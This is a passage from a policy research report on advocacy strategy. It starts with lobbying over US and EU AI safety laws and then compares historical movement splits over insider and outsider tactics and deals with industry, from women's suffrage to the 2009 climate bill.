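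State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, called the New York deal a pragmatic compromise. The law still requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, although the amendment narrowed what counts as an incident. Whether he conceded too much depends partly on what would have happened to the original law if he had refused.

A concession may also be temporary. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. California followed in September with a law that sets standards for organisations that evaluate AI systems but does not require developers to use them. Baumgartner and colleagues found policy change on 30 issues after two years and on 40 after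 four, so a researcher who studies only the first law may record a concession as permanent shortly before campaigners win it back elsewhere.

### Lobbying on AI laws

There is little quantitative evidence on AI laws, but counts of supporters have been a poor guide to outcomes. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 even though, according to LexisNexis, opponents outnumbered supporters three to one. Governor Newsom then vetoed it. In New York, 73 of the 79 letters to legislators supported the RAISE Act, as did 84 percent of New Yorkers in polls. The legislature passed it, but Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on the amendment. In both states the governor affected the outcome more than the balance of supporters and opponents did, much as Baumgartner and colleagues found for presidents, though two bills cannot establish a pattern.

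Brookings' *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* compared states on six conditions, including the governor's party and how the state usually votes. The comparison helps explain where AI bills pass, but it counts a bill as passed even if its main duties were removed. The balance of lobbying may also be changing. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* reported in September 2026 that groups in favour of tougher rules now had enough money, some of it from sources connected to Anthropic, to keep a steady presence in state capitals.

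Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted meetings about the European Union's AI Act in 2023. Corporate interests accounted for 66 percent of those with members of the European Parliament and 86 percent of those with senior European Commission officials. According to the group's *Coded for Privileged Access*, negotiators then weakened most of the binding duties on general-purpose AI and moved important safeguards into a voluntary code of practice. This sequence is consistent with industry influence, but national governments had their own reasons to protect local AI companies, and a count of meetings cannot separate the two explanations.

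Two studies come closer to measuring success by comparing what groups asked for with what they got. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) covers half of that comparison by recording what businesses and other groups wanted from the regulation. Lake (2026), in a master's thesis at Leiden University, compared submissions to the Commission's 2020 consultation with the Act as adopted in 2024. He found that groups divided according to beliefs about AI that were shared across industry and civil society. If so, researchers who sort AI lobbyists into companies and campaigners will miss some important alliances, and may mistake shared beliefs between a company and a campaigner for a deal.

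### Issues and agreements that leave no record

Baumgartner and colleagues could study an issue only if at least one lobbyist was working on it. The Cato Institute's review of their book highlights their argument that the problems of the poor never reach the congressional agenda. A sample like theirs would have included a ban on superintelligence only if a lobbyist they interviewed was working on it at the time. Their method also undercounts disputes that take place entirely in agencies or courts, where much of the enforcement of AI laws will happen.

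Some organisations get what they want without lobbying. *Structural lobbying power?* surveyed the leaders of interest groups in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic. Larger organisations reported more success even when they hardly lobbied, and so did business groups and organisations from economically important sectors on Covid policy. These are leaders' own impressions, but officials have obvious reasons to consider a large employer's interests even when it doesn't lobby them. A study that attributes success only to lobbying would miss this, and might conclude that a company has little influence because it rarely lobbies.

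The most important bargains may take place in private. New York's governor can negotiate amendments with a bill's authors after the legislature has passed it, and the public does not learn the details. In California, the office of Scott Wiener, SB 53's main sponsor, did not respond to a request for records of its contacts with industry, and legislative officials declined to release them under an exemption in state law. Researchers can compare drafts, but a sponsor who expects a veto may leave a provision out of the first draft. The company that would have opposed the provision then gets its way without appearing in any record, and a campaigner who gave it up in a private meeting appears never to have wanted it.

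## Past splits over insider and outsider tactics

The American movements for women's suffrage, civil rights, AIDS treatment and, in the 1960s and 1970s, women's equality all quarrelled over how far to work with officials and how far to embarrass them. Their activists left letters, minutes and memoirs that often show who met whom, who walked out and why, whereas governors and companies can keep a bargain over an AI bill private for years. All four movements won large changes in law, so they are no guide to how often a split destroys a movement. They are more useful for seeing what each faction contributed and whether it needed a split to do so.

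### Two splits over votes for women

In 1869 the American Equal Rights Association, which campaigned for voting rights for both black people and women, broke up over the Fifteenth Amendment. The amendment barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race but did not mention sex. Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Susan B. Anthony opposed it, sometimes in openly racist terms, and founded the National Woman Suffrage Association. Lucy Stone and her allies thought that winning the vote for black men was too urgent to delay, and founded the rival American Woman Suffrage Association.

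The rivals also chose different strategies. Stanton and Anthony sought a constitutional amendment giving women the vote, campaigned on divorce and pay too, and were more willing to break rules. Anthony voted illegally in 1872 and refused to pay the $100 fine. Stone's association worked on state legislatures and referendums, kept mostly to the vote, and stayed friendly with the Republicans who had passed the Fifteenth Amendment. Both sides wanted women to vote, but no single measure had the whole movement's support.

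Neither association made much progress. The Senate rejected a women's suffrage amendment by 34 votes to 16 in 1887, and suffragists lost every state referendum held between 1869 and 1890. Wyoming and Utah, then territories, gave women the vote around the time of the split, but mostly for local reasons.

The associations merged in 1890 as the National American Woman Suffrage Association, which provides a rough check on whether division had been the problem. Colorado, Utah and Idaho adopted women's suffrage by 1896, but the united movement then won no more states for fourteen years. It faced brewers who expected women to vote for prohibition, and Southern politicians who wanted no federal interference in their elections. Some historians doubt that the 1869 split was a loss at all. Ellen Carol DuBois argued in 1978 that it freed suffragists from relying on abolitionists and Republicans and let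 them build their own movement. That benefit would have taken decades to affect any law, so it is hard to confirm or refute.

The next split was more plainly about tactics. Alice Paul and Lucy Burns had learned militant tactics in Britain's suffrage campaign. In March 1913, while running the National American's committee on Congress, they led a parade of more than 5,000 women through Washington the day before Woodrow Wilson's inauguration. They then set up the Congressional Union, which split from the National American early in 1914 and later became the National Woman's Party. Paul wanted to punish the party in power by campaigning against every Democrat in the western states where women already voted, including the suffrage supporters the National American was counting on.

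For nearly two years the factions did not support the same amendment. The National American's lobbyists backed one that would have required a state to hold a suffrage referendum whenever 8 percent of its voters asked for one. Paul's group considered this a distraction and kept supporting the older text, which barred states from denying women the vote. The National American dropped its alternative at the end of 1915, and its new president, Carrie Chapman Catt, soon combined state campaigns with a push for the amendment Paul wanted.

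In January 1917 Paul's supporters began picketing the White House. They continued after the United States entered the First World War, and some carried banners addressed to "Kaiser Wilson". Police arrested hundreds of them, and prison staff force-fed those who went on hunger strike. Catt disowned the pickets, offered the government her association's help with the war, and kept her access to Wilson. She also had the financial independence to disagree with him, because the magazine publisher Miriam Leslie had left her a fortune for the cause, of which just under $1 million reached the campaign.

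Wilson endorsed the amendment on 9 January 1918, and the House of Representatives passed it the next day with exactly the two-thirds it needed. Historians who credit the pickets point out that the authorities had released the last large group of prisoners only six weeks earlier, after weeks of bad publicity. But New York, which had the most members in the House, had voted to let women vote on 6 November 1917, so its congressmen would soon face women at the polls. Both events came shortly before Wilson's announcement, so the timing doesn't show which one moved him. Women's war work gave him a respectable reason to change his mind either way.

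In October 1918 the Senate still fell two votes short of passing the amendment. In that autumn's elections the National American campaigned against four hostile senators and helped to unseat two of them. It chose its targets regardless of party, but it had moved closer to the electoral punishment it had once condemned Paul for using. The new Congress passed the amendment in June 1919, and enough states had ratified it by August 1920. Radicals can therefore influence moderates by example as well as by contrast or threat, though Catt was a pragmatic organiser and might have targeted senators without Paul's example.

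### Civil rights groups and their donors

Haines's study of civil rights organisations is still the main evidence that radicals help moderates raise money. He tracked the organisations' "exogenous income" from 1952 to 1970, meaning the money they received from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and governments. He ranked seven organisations from moderate to radical: the National Urban League, the NAACP, the Legal Defense Fund, the Southern Regional Council, Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC).

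According to Morgan, the moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the income of the whole movement rose dramatically in the 1960s. After 1965 the income of SNCC and CORE generally fell. Haines concluded that the radicals had caused the rise in the moderates' income. Morgan objects that 46 percent of Haines's figures are estimates or missing, and that his funding data leave out the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, who in his account drove whites towards the moderates.

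Large errors in individual years probably wouldn't erase a general rise over thirteen years. The timing is a bigger problem. The moderates' income began to rise three years before SNCC existed and nine years before its leaders took up the slogan "Black Power". The radicals of those early years can only have been people such as King, whose Montgomery bus boycott ended in December 1956 and who is now considered the model of a moderate. Until 1965, income also grew across the movement as a whole, as one would expect if protest simply made donors care more about civil rights. Donors seem to have chosen one wing over the other only after 1965, when the incomes of the moderates and the radicals diverged.

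The Southern Regional Council, one of the seven organisations, complicates the ranking further. From 1962 it ran the Voter Education Project, which passed foundation money to other civil rights groups, including SNCC and CORE, to register black voters. Some of a "moderate" organisation's income may therefore have paid for radicals' work. The Kennedy administration had encouraged the project, partly in the hope that activists would spend more time on registration and less on confrontations such as the Freedom Rides. Rising income can therefore reflect both a flank effect and the kind of movement capture that Francis found in the NAACP's earlier history.

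Until 1965 all the groups wanted federal laws to end segregation and protect voting rights, and they divided the work. According to NCRP's *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2023), King was the movement's public spokesman, while SNCC provided most of the tactical leadership for local sit-ins and registration drives. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson consulted the national leaders, and Clarence Mitchell of the NAACP did much of the lobbying in Congress. Haines counts the Civil Rights Act, the Voting Rights Act, the Economic Opportunity Act and the Elementary and Secondary Education Act among the gains.

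The open break came afterwards, during a march through Mississippi in June 1966. Roy Wilkins of the NAACP and Whitney Young of the Urban League wanted the march to build support for a civil rights bill then before Congress. SNCC and CORE insisted on a manifesto attacking the Johnson administration's record, and Wilkins and Young went home. The bill, which would have banned housing discrimination, died in the Senate that September. Congress passed a fair housing law only in April 1968, a week after King's murder. This sequence is weak evidence that movements lose legislation when they stop sharing a demand, because a united movement might well have lost the 1966 vote too. Housing discrimination was as common in the North as in the South, so the bill threatened many white voters who had supported the desegregation of Alabama, and riots in the cities had already hardened opinion.

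Scholars still disagree about how much radicals contributed. The sociologist J. Craig Jenkins praised Haines's *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970* for showing "beyond a doubt" that radicalism had helped on balance, but the data have too many gaps to support that certainty. The rival explanation is that the civil rights laws came from peaceful mass protest, Kennedy's assassination and the huge Democratic majority elected in 1964. Protest did matter locally. Jacobin's *How Local Civil Rights Protests Produced an Increase in War on Poverty* (2020) describes research by three social scientists, who found that counties with an active movement received almost 50 percent more federal anti-poverty spending than counties without one, and that spending rose with the level of activity. This supports outsider tactics in general but does not establish that the movement's moderates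 gained from having radicals beside them.

### ACT UP and the people who left it

The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) combined insider and outsider tactics for almost five years. Activists founded it in New York in March 1987, when thousands of people in the city were dying of AIDS and there was almost no treatment. Members had to accept only one principle, "direct action to end the AIDS crisis". Sarah Schulman, a former member who has written the group's history, told Ordower in *ACT UP Was a Vanguard Organization* that it decided by majority vote, and that members who disliked a project stayed out of it but did not stop it. This worked well until one project interfered with another.

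Some ACT UP members wanted meetings with the Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs for sale in the United States, but could not get them. In October 1988 the group besieged the agency's headquarters in Maryland. The next day, officials took a call from David Barr, one of the organisers. The government later adopted "parallel track", an ACT UP member's proposal to let some patients take experimental drugs outside clinical trials. Most of the protesters had not known that getting officials to take Barr's call was one of the aims. Schulman thinks things might have ended differently if they had.

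Combining talks with protest also worked on drug prices. Burroughs Wellcome, which sold the AIDS drug AZT, gave Peter Staley and Mark Harrington of ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee a meeting and a good lunch. Staley thought it did so because it feared a disruptive protest. The talks achieved nothing, so activists invaded the company's headquarters and then the New York Stock Exchange. Three days after the Stock Exchange protest, the company cut AZT's price by 20 percent, according to Schneps Media's 2021 review of Schulman's book.

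People who study these victories disagree about whether pressure or knowledge won them. According to *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context*, direct confrontations led to regulatory changes that sped up drug approval by two years or more. *Virtual diversity* accepts that protest may have made scientists look seriously at the activists' claims, but argues that the activists would have failed without learning enough science to propose workable trials. At a 1989 conference in Montreal, ACT UP presented a fifteen-page treatment agenda that "wowed the researchers in attendance", according to POZ (2014). Staley credits both pressure and knowledge. He told #MEAction's *The Inside/Outside Strategy* that demonstrations got activists into the room, because officials hoped a meeting would prevent more protests, and that expertise kept activists there.

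The activists may also have been right in a way that officials would eventually have seen on their own. Anthony Fauci, who directed federal research on AIDS, says in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership* that the old, rigid trial rules did not suit HIV and that the activists knew it. He said so decades later, when agreeing with them had no downside for him. At the time, Jim Eigo, who designed parallel track, sent him the proposal and got no answer until he shouted at Fauci during a public speech.

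Unequal access then divided ACT UP. The treatment activists were mostly white gay men, and some had been to Harvard. Drug companies excluded women from trials, which were the only way many patients could get treatment, and women in ACT UP fought for two years to get a meeting with Fauci. In 1990, Barr and Harrington urged ACT UP to stop its women from protesting at a session of an international AIDS conference, for fear of damaging relations with researchers, and the group voted to do so. The women thought the insiders were putting their own access ahead of other patients' needs.

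Harrington makes a different complaint in *AIDS Activism as Religious Cult*. He says some factions wanted to withdraw from research meetings and stop two trials when they could have proposed improvements. Critics of one trial, ACTG 076, objected that it treated pregnant women mainly as a risk to their babies. It later found that AZT cut mother-to-baby transmission of HIV by about two-thirds. The other, ACTG 175, found that a pair of drugs worked better than AZT alone. Harrington claims that neither discovery would have happened if the critics had won. This is probably an exaggeration, since a European trial reached much the same conclusion about drug pairs at about the same time. Still, the dispute was serious because the factions were asking the same officials for opposite things.

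In January 1992 about a dozen members of the committee left to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG). The founders said infighting was hindering their work on research and treatment, according to TAG's *Annals of Crisis*. A critical article in a left-wing publication at the time, now in the Marxists Internet Archive's *ACT-UP and the AIDS Crisis*, described the group as wealthy, influential and invitation-only.

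The activists who left ACT UP to form TAG kept protesting. In September 1991, while still part of ACT UP, they had unfurled a giant condom over the house of Senator Jesse Helms, as The Advocate's *Why ACT UP Mattered* recounts. Five days after the split, eight members chained themselves to trucks at a drug company in Massachusetts. By leaving, they gained the freedom to decide quickly among people who agreed with one another.

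Treatment Action Group's *TAG at Ten* gives the dates of what followed. In February 1992 its members met the deputy director of the Office of AIDS Research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency. They published a critique of the agency's AIDS research in July and discussed it with the NIH's director in September. By December they were meeting the staff of Congressman Henry Waxman and Senator Ted Kennedy about turning their recommendations into law. The NIH Revitalization Act of June 1993 gave the Office of AIDS Research much more control over the agency's AIDS budget. This is close to a textbook case of insiders influencing the text of a law, though Bill Clinton's election in November 1992 had also given AIDS advocates a friendlier White House.

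The same Act required government-funded clinical research to include women and minorities. This was close to what TAG's critics had wanted, although women in Congress had pressed for it for their own reasons. After four years of protest by ACT UP's women, federal health officials also widened the definition of AIDS from January 1993 to include conditions such as invasive cervical cancer. Until then, women with those conditions often could not claim disability benefits. Both factions therefore won something important from different officials within eighteen months of the split.

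ACT UP itself shrank from some 70 chapters worldwide at its peak to about a dozen by 2001, when the New York group had only 15 to 20 regulars (POZ 2001). Schulman thinks the split signaled the decline. When researchers later asked former members in New York why they had left, 36 percent mentioned the group's splintering, but 42 percent said they had been ready to move on and 27 percent were exhausted. Many other members had died. ACT UP was probably failing before the treatment activists left, so its decline may well have contributed to the split rather than the other way around. Schulman regrets that ACT UP did not heal, because it might then have helped build a broad movement for universal healthcare, though nobody can measure that possible loss.

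### The women who left NOW

In November 1967 the National Organization for Women (NOW) held its second national conference. *Message to all NOW Members from President, Betty Friedan* (Friedan, 1968) reports that 105 of NOW's 1,122 members attended. They voted to support the repeal of all abortion laws and an Equal Rights Amendment to the Constitution, two decisions that would drive other members out. NOW had only $826.69 in the bank at the time.

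NOW lost its union allies over the amendment. The amendment would have given women the same legal rights as men, and so struck down laws that limited women's working hours or the weights they had to lift. Unions had fought for those laws. The Feminist Majority Foundation's *Part II* records that the United Auto Workers withdrew its support and its members left NOW's board. NOW's secretary-treasurer, Caroline Davis, was an official of that union, and NOW (1967) lists her among the officers absent from the conference. The union had also been doing much of NOW's office work. The quarrel ended unusually well, with the union endorsing the amendment in 1970 after courts and regulators had begun to treat the protective laws as discrimination.

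The Ohio members who left NOW to found the Women's Equity Action League (WEAL) in 1968 did so partly over abortion. They also disliked NOW's pickets and demonstrations and planned to rely on education, lawsuits and legislation instead, according to SNAC's *Women's Equity Action League*. They saw NOW as the movement's radical flank. In *Infighting and Innovation*, Kretschmer told Porter Magee that WEAL's founders said they could not stay in NOW but imagined a strong partnership with it.

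WEAL's great success began when Bernice Sandler, who taught at the University of Maryland, learned from a footnote that a presidential order against discrimination by government contractors also covered sex. Most universities had government contracts. In an account published by Alexander Street, Sandler says she called the Labor Department and reached Vincent Macaluso, an official who had been waiting for somebody to use the order in this way. They planned the complaint together. On 31 January 1970 WEAL charged every university and college in the country with sex discrimination.

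Nearly 250 complaints against particular institutions followed, along with a class action against all the medical schools, according to WETA's *Title IX* (2025). Sandler then worked with members of Congress, which in 1972 passed Title IX, the law against sex discrimination in federally funded education. WEAL went on to monitor how officials enforced the law, which suited a small group with lawyers better than one that relied on picketing.

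It is less clear that WEAL did anything NOW could not have done. Sandler relied on a change to the presidential order that NOW had campaigned for, and filing a complaint required no particular reputation. With Macaluso in the Labor Department and Representative Edith Green holding hearings in Congress, Sandler might have succeeded with any organization's backing. But WEAL, unlike NOW, took no position on abortion, so a cautious professor or a Republican congresswoman could support its work on hiring without having to explain any other position. That probably widened the campaign, though nobody has counted the supporters who would have refused to work with NOW.

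Historians also disagree about which wing of the wider women's movement deserves the credit. Many have written mostly about the young radicals of women's liberation. Christine Stansell argued in 2009 that liberal insiders did more to advance the feminist agenda, according to the review *Katherine Turk's The Women of NOW*. The radicals' groups tended to burn out within a few years, while NOW lasted. But an organisation's lifespan is a poor measure of its influence, because a group that disappears can still change what the groups that outlast it ask for.

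Kretschmer traced roughly 25 schisms inside NOW and found that the vast majority of the new groups thrived and kept working with it. One was Catholics for Choice, which could make a religious argument for abortion rights that would have sounded odd from NOW. Her sample probably overrepresents successful splits, because a breakaway group that folded within months would have left little evidence.

### How the cases fit the four conditions

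The table compares the splits on the four conditions for a useful split. Its entries are judgements, and others who know the same history could dispute several of them.

| Split | Wings distinct? | Shared demand? | Opponents exploited the split? | Insiders independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffrage, 1869–1890 | Yes | On the vote, not on the route to it | Little sign of it | Partly, with close ties to Republicans |
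| Suffrage, 1914–1920 | Yes, after the National American disowned the pickets | Only from the end of 1915 | They tried, calling all suffragists disloyal | Yes, after the Leslie bequest |
| Civil rights, from 1966 | To donors, less so to voters | Weaker after 1965 | Yes, by blaming the whole movement for riots | Partly, with ties to the White House and foundations |
| ACT UP and TAG, 1992 | Yes, officials knew them personally | On research money, not on trials | Little sign of it | Partly, with valuable access to officials |
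| NOW and WEAL, 1968 | Yes | Yes, on jobs and education | Little sign of it | Yes |

Of the four conditions, a shared demand best matches the record of legal change. The suffragists won their amendment after both wings had settled on the same text, and WEAL and NOW never disagreed about hiring. The civil rights groups lost a bill soon after they stopped campaigning for it together. But a shared demand was hardly enough by itself. In January 1915, while the suffragists were backing different amendments, the House voted 204 to 174 against the one that eventually became law. The amendment needed a two-thirds majority, and agreement among suffragists would not have closed a gap that large.

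The wings were distinct in almost every case, so distinctness cannot explain why some splits went better than others. It also did harm. Catt kept her access by publicly disowning women who were on hunger strike in prison. Fauci could easily tell Harrington from the women who were shouting at him, and partly as a result, the women went two years without a meeting. Schulman's phrase for this is "demographics determined access". When officials find a split convenient, that may be partly because it excuses them from listening to the people with the most inconvenient demands.

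Independence is the hardest to judge. In February 1992, a month after the split, ACT UP debated whether Staley was colluding with drug companies by asking them to pay for community-based trials. He was asking for the patients' benefit, and there is no evidence that he softened a demand in return. But money is not the only source of dependence. Treatment activists who spent much of their time with researchers came to share many of their views about what made a good trial. The women who were not in those meetings called this co-optation, though an observer who agreed with the researchers would call it learning.

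The effect of a split also depended on who left. The militants walked out of the National American, which kept its lobbyists and local branches and eventually had access to the president. In NOW and ACT UP, the insiders left. NOW recovered easily and had tens of thousands of members within a decade. ACT UP did not recover as easily, perhaps because the people who formed TAG took much of its scientific knowledge and its best government contacts, whereas those who left NOW to found WEAL were a small group from one state. Illness and death were also reducing ACT UP's membership throughout these years, and a movement with healthy members might have replaced a dozen experts.

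## Past splits over working with industry or government

Peter Staley of ACT UP had only asked drug companies to pay for trials. In four other American disputes, insiders went further and helped negotiate the terms of a law or treaty with the industry or government their movement wanted to restrain. Others in each movement thought the terms were too weak.

| Dispute | Insiders' access | What they gave up | What critics did | What became law |
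|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, 1997–98 | A part in secret talks with cigarette makers | Some of the public's rights to sue | Campaigned against any legal protection for the companies | No federal law, but a settlement between the companies and 46 states |
| Climate, 2007–10 | Joint drafting with large companies | Free pollution permits and, later, some regulators' powers | Withheld support or backed a rival bill | Nothing, because the House bill died in the Senate |
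| Trade, 1993 | Talks with the White House | Their freedom to oppose the trade deal | Sued the government and lobbied against the deal | The trade deal, with a weak environmental agreement |
| Nuclear tests, 1957–63 | Posts as presidential advisers | Open doubts about nuclear deterrence, on one account | Petitioned for a complete ban | A treaty that still allowed underground tests |

Whether insiders settled for too little depends on what would have happened if they had refused. Suppose a deal is worth 5 to the movement and a stronger law is worth 10. If the movement holds out, it wins the stronger law with probability *p* and otherwise gets a fallback worth *f*. Holding out is better on average when 10*p* + *f*(1 − *p*) is more than 5. That requires a better than even chance of winning the stronger law if the fallback is worth nothing, but only a better than one in six chance if the fallback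 is worth 4. Judging a past deal therefore requires evidence about how much further the other side would have gone and what the movement could have got without a deal.

### The tobacco settlement

Cigarette makers began secret talks with several state attorneys general in 1996 because states were suing them. Mississippi sued first, in 1994, to recover the cost of treating poor smokers, and 41 states had sued by the end of 1997. Matthew Myers of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids joined the second round of talks as an adviser to the attorneys general. His colleagues had begged him to stay out, according to Multinational Monitor.

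Negotiators announced a proposed settlement with the tobacco companies on 20 June 1997. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, limit their advertising and accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration. In return, Congress would ban class actions against them and punitive damages for past misconduct. Bloch, Daynard and Roemer (1998) recount the argument that followed. Supporters said the right to sue had been of little use, since the companies had lost only one case in nearly forty years. Opponents thought the courts were turning against the industry and feared that its lobbyists would use a federal law to preempt stronger state and local ones.

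Health groups formed two rival coalitions. ENACT, which included the American Cancer Society and other large national groups, said it would judge any bill as a whole. Save Lives, Not Tobacco, which had very little money and more than 350 member groups, most of them local, rejected all special legal protection for tobacco companies. California Healthline's *Public Health* reported that C. Everett Koop, a former Surgeon General, refused to speak for ENACT because its programme "aims so low". In February 1998, Koop and David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, held a press conference to show a united front against legal protection. Five ENACT members surprised them by releasing a letter that accepted such protection "in some limited way".

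A White House briefing paper in the files of the Domestic Policy Council described ENACT's members as generally more moderate than Koop and Kessler. ENACT had access to the White House, which also wanted the coalition's help in passing the bill. Reed (1998), in *Meeting with ENACT*, briefed the president's chief of staff on a meeting at which the coalition would complain that senators were draining health money from the bill. Reed advised him to promise to restore the funds and to encourage the groups to work hard for the bill's passage.

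That bill, sponsored by Senator John McCain, was tougher than the 1997 proposal. It would have raised at least $516 billion over 25 years, according to Time's *Up in Smoke*, and replaced most of the legal protection with a cap of $6.5 billion a year on the companies' lawsuit payments. A committee approved it by 19 votes to 1, and the companies abandoned the deal. CancerNetwork's *Senate Bill Prompts Tobacco to Withdraw From Settlement* reported that some people in Congress and the White House thought they were bluffing, but the companies spent $40 million on advertisements against the bill. Save Lives meanwhile lobbied for an amendment to remove the remaining protection, and some Republicans voted with its supporters because they hoped the change would wreck the bill. In June 1998 the bill's sponsors fell short of the 60 votes needed to end debate.

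The critics had therefore helped to raise the price, as theorists say a radical flank can, but it went past what the companies would pay. The companies had accepted $368.5 billion with strong legal protection and refused $516 billion with weak protection. Because the money and the protection changed together, nobody can tell from this which change broke the deal.

In November 1998 the tobacco companies settled with 46 states for $206 billion over 25 years. They accepted some limits on advertising and got no protection from lawsuits by smokers. Four other states had already settled for about $36 billion, which brought the total to about $242 billion, roughly a third less than the 1997 proposal. *Tobacco Settlement Seen as Opportunity Lost* (2004) criticized the settlement for letting states spend the money almost as they liked.

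Six years later, *The "Global Settlement" with the Tobacco Industry* (Givel and Glantz, 2004) compared the failed proposal with what campaigners had won since. It found that, apart from FDA regulation, they had achieved many of the proposal's policies and several that went further. Stanton Glantz had been one of the proposal's fiercest opponents, which gave him a reason to reach this conclusion. But the Chicago Sun-Times' *Tobacco Settlement Has Failed to Clear the Air* (2003) also reported progress on local laws, with about 1,650 communities restricting smoking in public by 2003, over 20 percent more than in 1998.

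The insiders' strongest argument concerns FDA regulation, which Congress did not authorise until 2009. Myers's organisation had negotiated that law with Philip Morris, the largest cigarette maker. It left smokers free to sue, so the companies eventually accepted regulation without the protection they had demanded in 1997, but this took eleven more years. Smoking was killing about 440,000 Americans a year. If regulation had prevented even 1 percent of those deaths (an invented figure), the delay would have led to about 48,000 deaths. Some campaigners thought even the 2009 law conceded too much. *Compromise or Capitulation?* compares it with the cigarette labelling law of 1965, which put warnings on packets but preempted state and local controls on advertising for decades.

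On balance, the critics seem to have been right about the courts but wrong about Congress. A Senate bill with no legal protection for the companies had dozens of Democratic sponsors, but everyone involved knew it could not pass. Refusing the deal was reasonable because the lawsuits could go ahead without Congress. Bloch and Daynard had sided with the critics, yet they and Roemer concluded that the health groups' failure to unite had done harm.

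Better evidence may exist among the roughly 30 million documents that the Minnesota settlement forced the tobacco companies to make public. Any that record how much the companies would have paid in 1997, and for how much legal protection, could resolve part of the dispute, though companies usually keep their lawyers' advice on such questions secret. The other part is whether the original proposal could have passed if every health group had supported it. Private counts of senators' votes from the summer of 1997 would help answer that.

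### The climate bill of 2009

The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) went public in January 2007, bringing together the heads of more than two dozen large companies and the leaders of groups such as the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council. They wanted cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit within the limit. The environmental leaders hoped the companies would bring Republican votes. In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212.

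The environmental groups made concessions in return. The House bill would have given away most of the permits at first and let companies meet part of their obligations by paying for cuts elsewhere. Later, USCAP's allies in the Senate were willing to strip the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of its power to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act.

*Naming the Problem* (Skocpol 2013) explains why the environmental groups made most of the concessions. A company could bargain inside USCAP for favourable terms and also belong to a trade association that lobbied against the bill. The environmental groups could not hedge in this way, because campaigning for tougher terms than those they had just negotiated would have collapsed the partnership, and they had no other plan. Her account illustrates a dependence that wasn't financial, since companies and environmental groups paid the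 same dues of $100,000 a year.

Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the campaign group 350.org had disliked the approach from the start. After a BP oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, groups on the left opposed the Senate drafts more strongly. Other critics supported a rival bill by Senators Maria Cantwell and Susan Collins, which would have returned most of the money from permits to the public. Mother Jones' *Is Cap and Trade To Blame* argued that quarrels over such alternatives had divided the bill's supporters and given wavering senators an excuse not to back it. In July 2010 the Democratic leader in the Senate abandoned the effort without a vote.

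Skocpol explains the failure of cap and trade by comparing it with health insurance reform, which Congress passed in March 2010. Health reformers had built Health Care for America Now, a network of unions and community groups in dozens of states, with about $47 million. It campaigned for a government-run insurance option and attacked private insurers while other reformers negotiated with them. When it lost the government option, it dropped the demand and pressed Congress to pass the bill anyway. Climate campaigners had more money but spent much of it on television advertisements with vague slogans about jobs. In a May 2009 poll, only 24 percent of Americans said they understood what cap and trade was.

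In *Why the climate bill failed*, Eric Pooley, a journalist who had by then joined the Environmental Defense Fund, objected to this account. He says that USCAP was only ever meant to be half of the campaign, and that this half worked because it got the bill through the House. He blames the failure of the other half, the public campaign, partly on groups with strong local networks that stayed out of the fight because the bill did not excite them. Skocpol also thinks the critics should have asked whether they could have done more to get a basic law passed and strengthen it later. Both agree that the movement lacked outside pressure, but they disagree about whether insiders could have built it in time.

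Other replies put more weight on the Senate. In Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight*, David Roberts accepted most of Skocpol's argument but thought the bill would have passed if the recession had come at another time or 51 votes had been enough. Skocpol answered in *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate* that more than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule out passing a climate bill with 51 votes. Time concluded that there was "no path to 60" that year, whatever the bill's design.

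The vote counts support this last view and weaken the comparison with health reform. The Democrats briefly had 60 senators and passed their health bill with no Republican votes. On climate they were bound to lose members from coal and oil states, and 44 House Democrats had already voted against the bill. So they needed Republicans, who by 2010 feared primary challenges from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement. A national network of unions and churches might have steadied some nervous Democrats, but it probably would not have won over Republican senators who feared a primary challenge.

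The deal was probably close to the best available in the House, where four more defections would have sunk the bill. In the Senate, probably no deal was possible. The critics' rival bill would have had the same problem, and it looked cleaner partly because nobody had yet had to find 60 votes for it. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Michael Levi pointed out that its sponsors might have had to add concessions, such as limits on the EPA, to pass it.

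The critics did have a fallback, because the EPA kept its powers. Skocpol acknowledged in 2013 that groups which preferred regulation to a weak law might turn out to be right. Regulation tightened standards for cars, but the Supreme Court suspended the EPA's main rule for power plants in 2016 and it never took effect. Bill McKibben, the founder of 350.org, had a different reason to refuse a weak law. He argued in Grist's *Beyond baby steps* that a partial measure helps with health care but may not help much with a problem that has a deadline. In the calculation above, that would make the deal worth much less than 5. Vote counts cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about how much a weak law would help the climate.

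Skocpol's claim about networks is easier to test. If outside pressure saved the health bill, Democrats in districts where Health Care for America Now was strong should have held firm in early 2010 more often than similar Democrats elsewhere. Researchers would have to account for how organisers chose where to work, and might struggle to find a comparison group because the network covered so many Democratic districts.

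### The environmental side agreement to NAFTA

The United States, Canada and Mexico signed the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in December 1992. Environmentalists feared that factories would move to wherever enforcement was weakest, and that companies would use trade law to challenge environmental standards. President Clinton promised to negotiate a side agreement before asking Congress to approve the deal.

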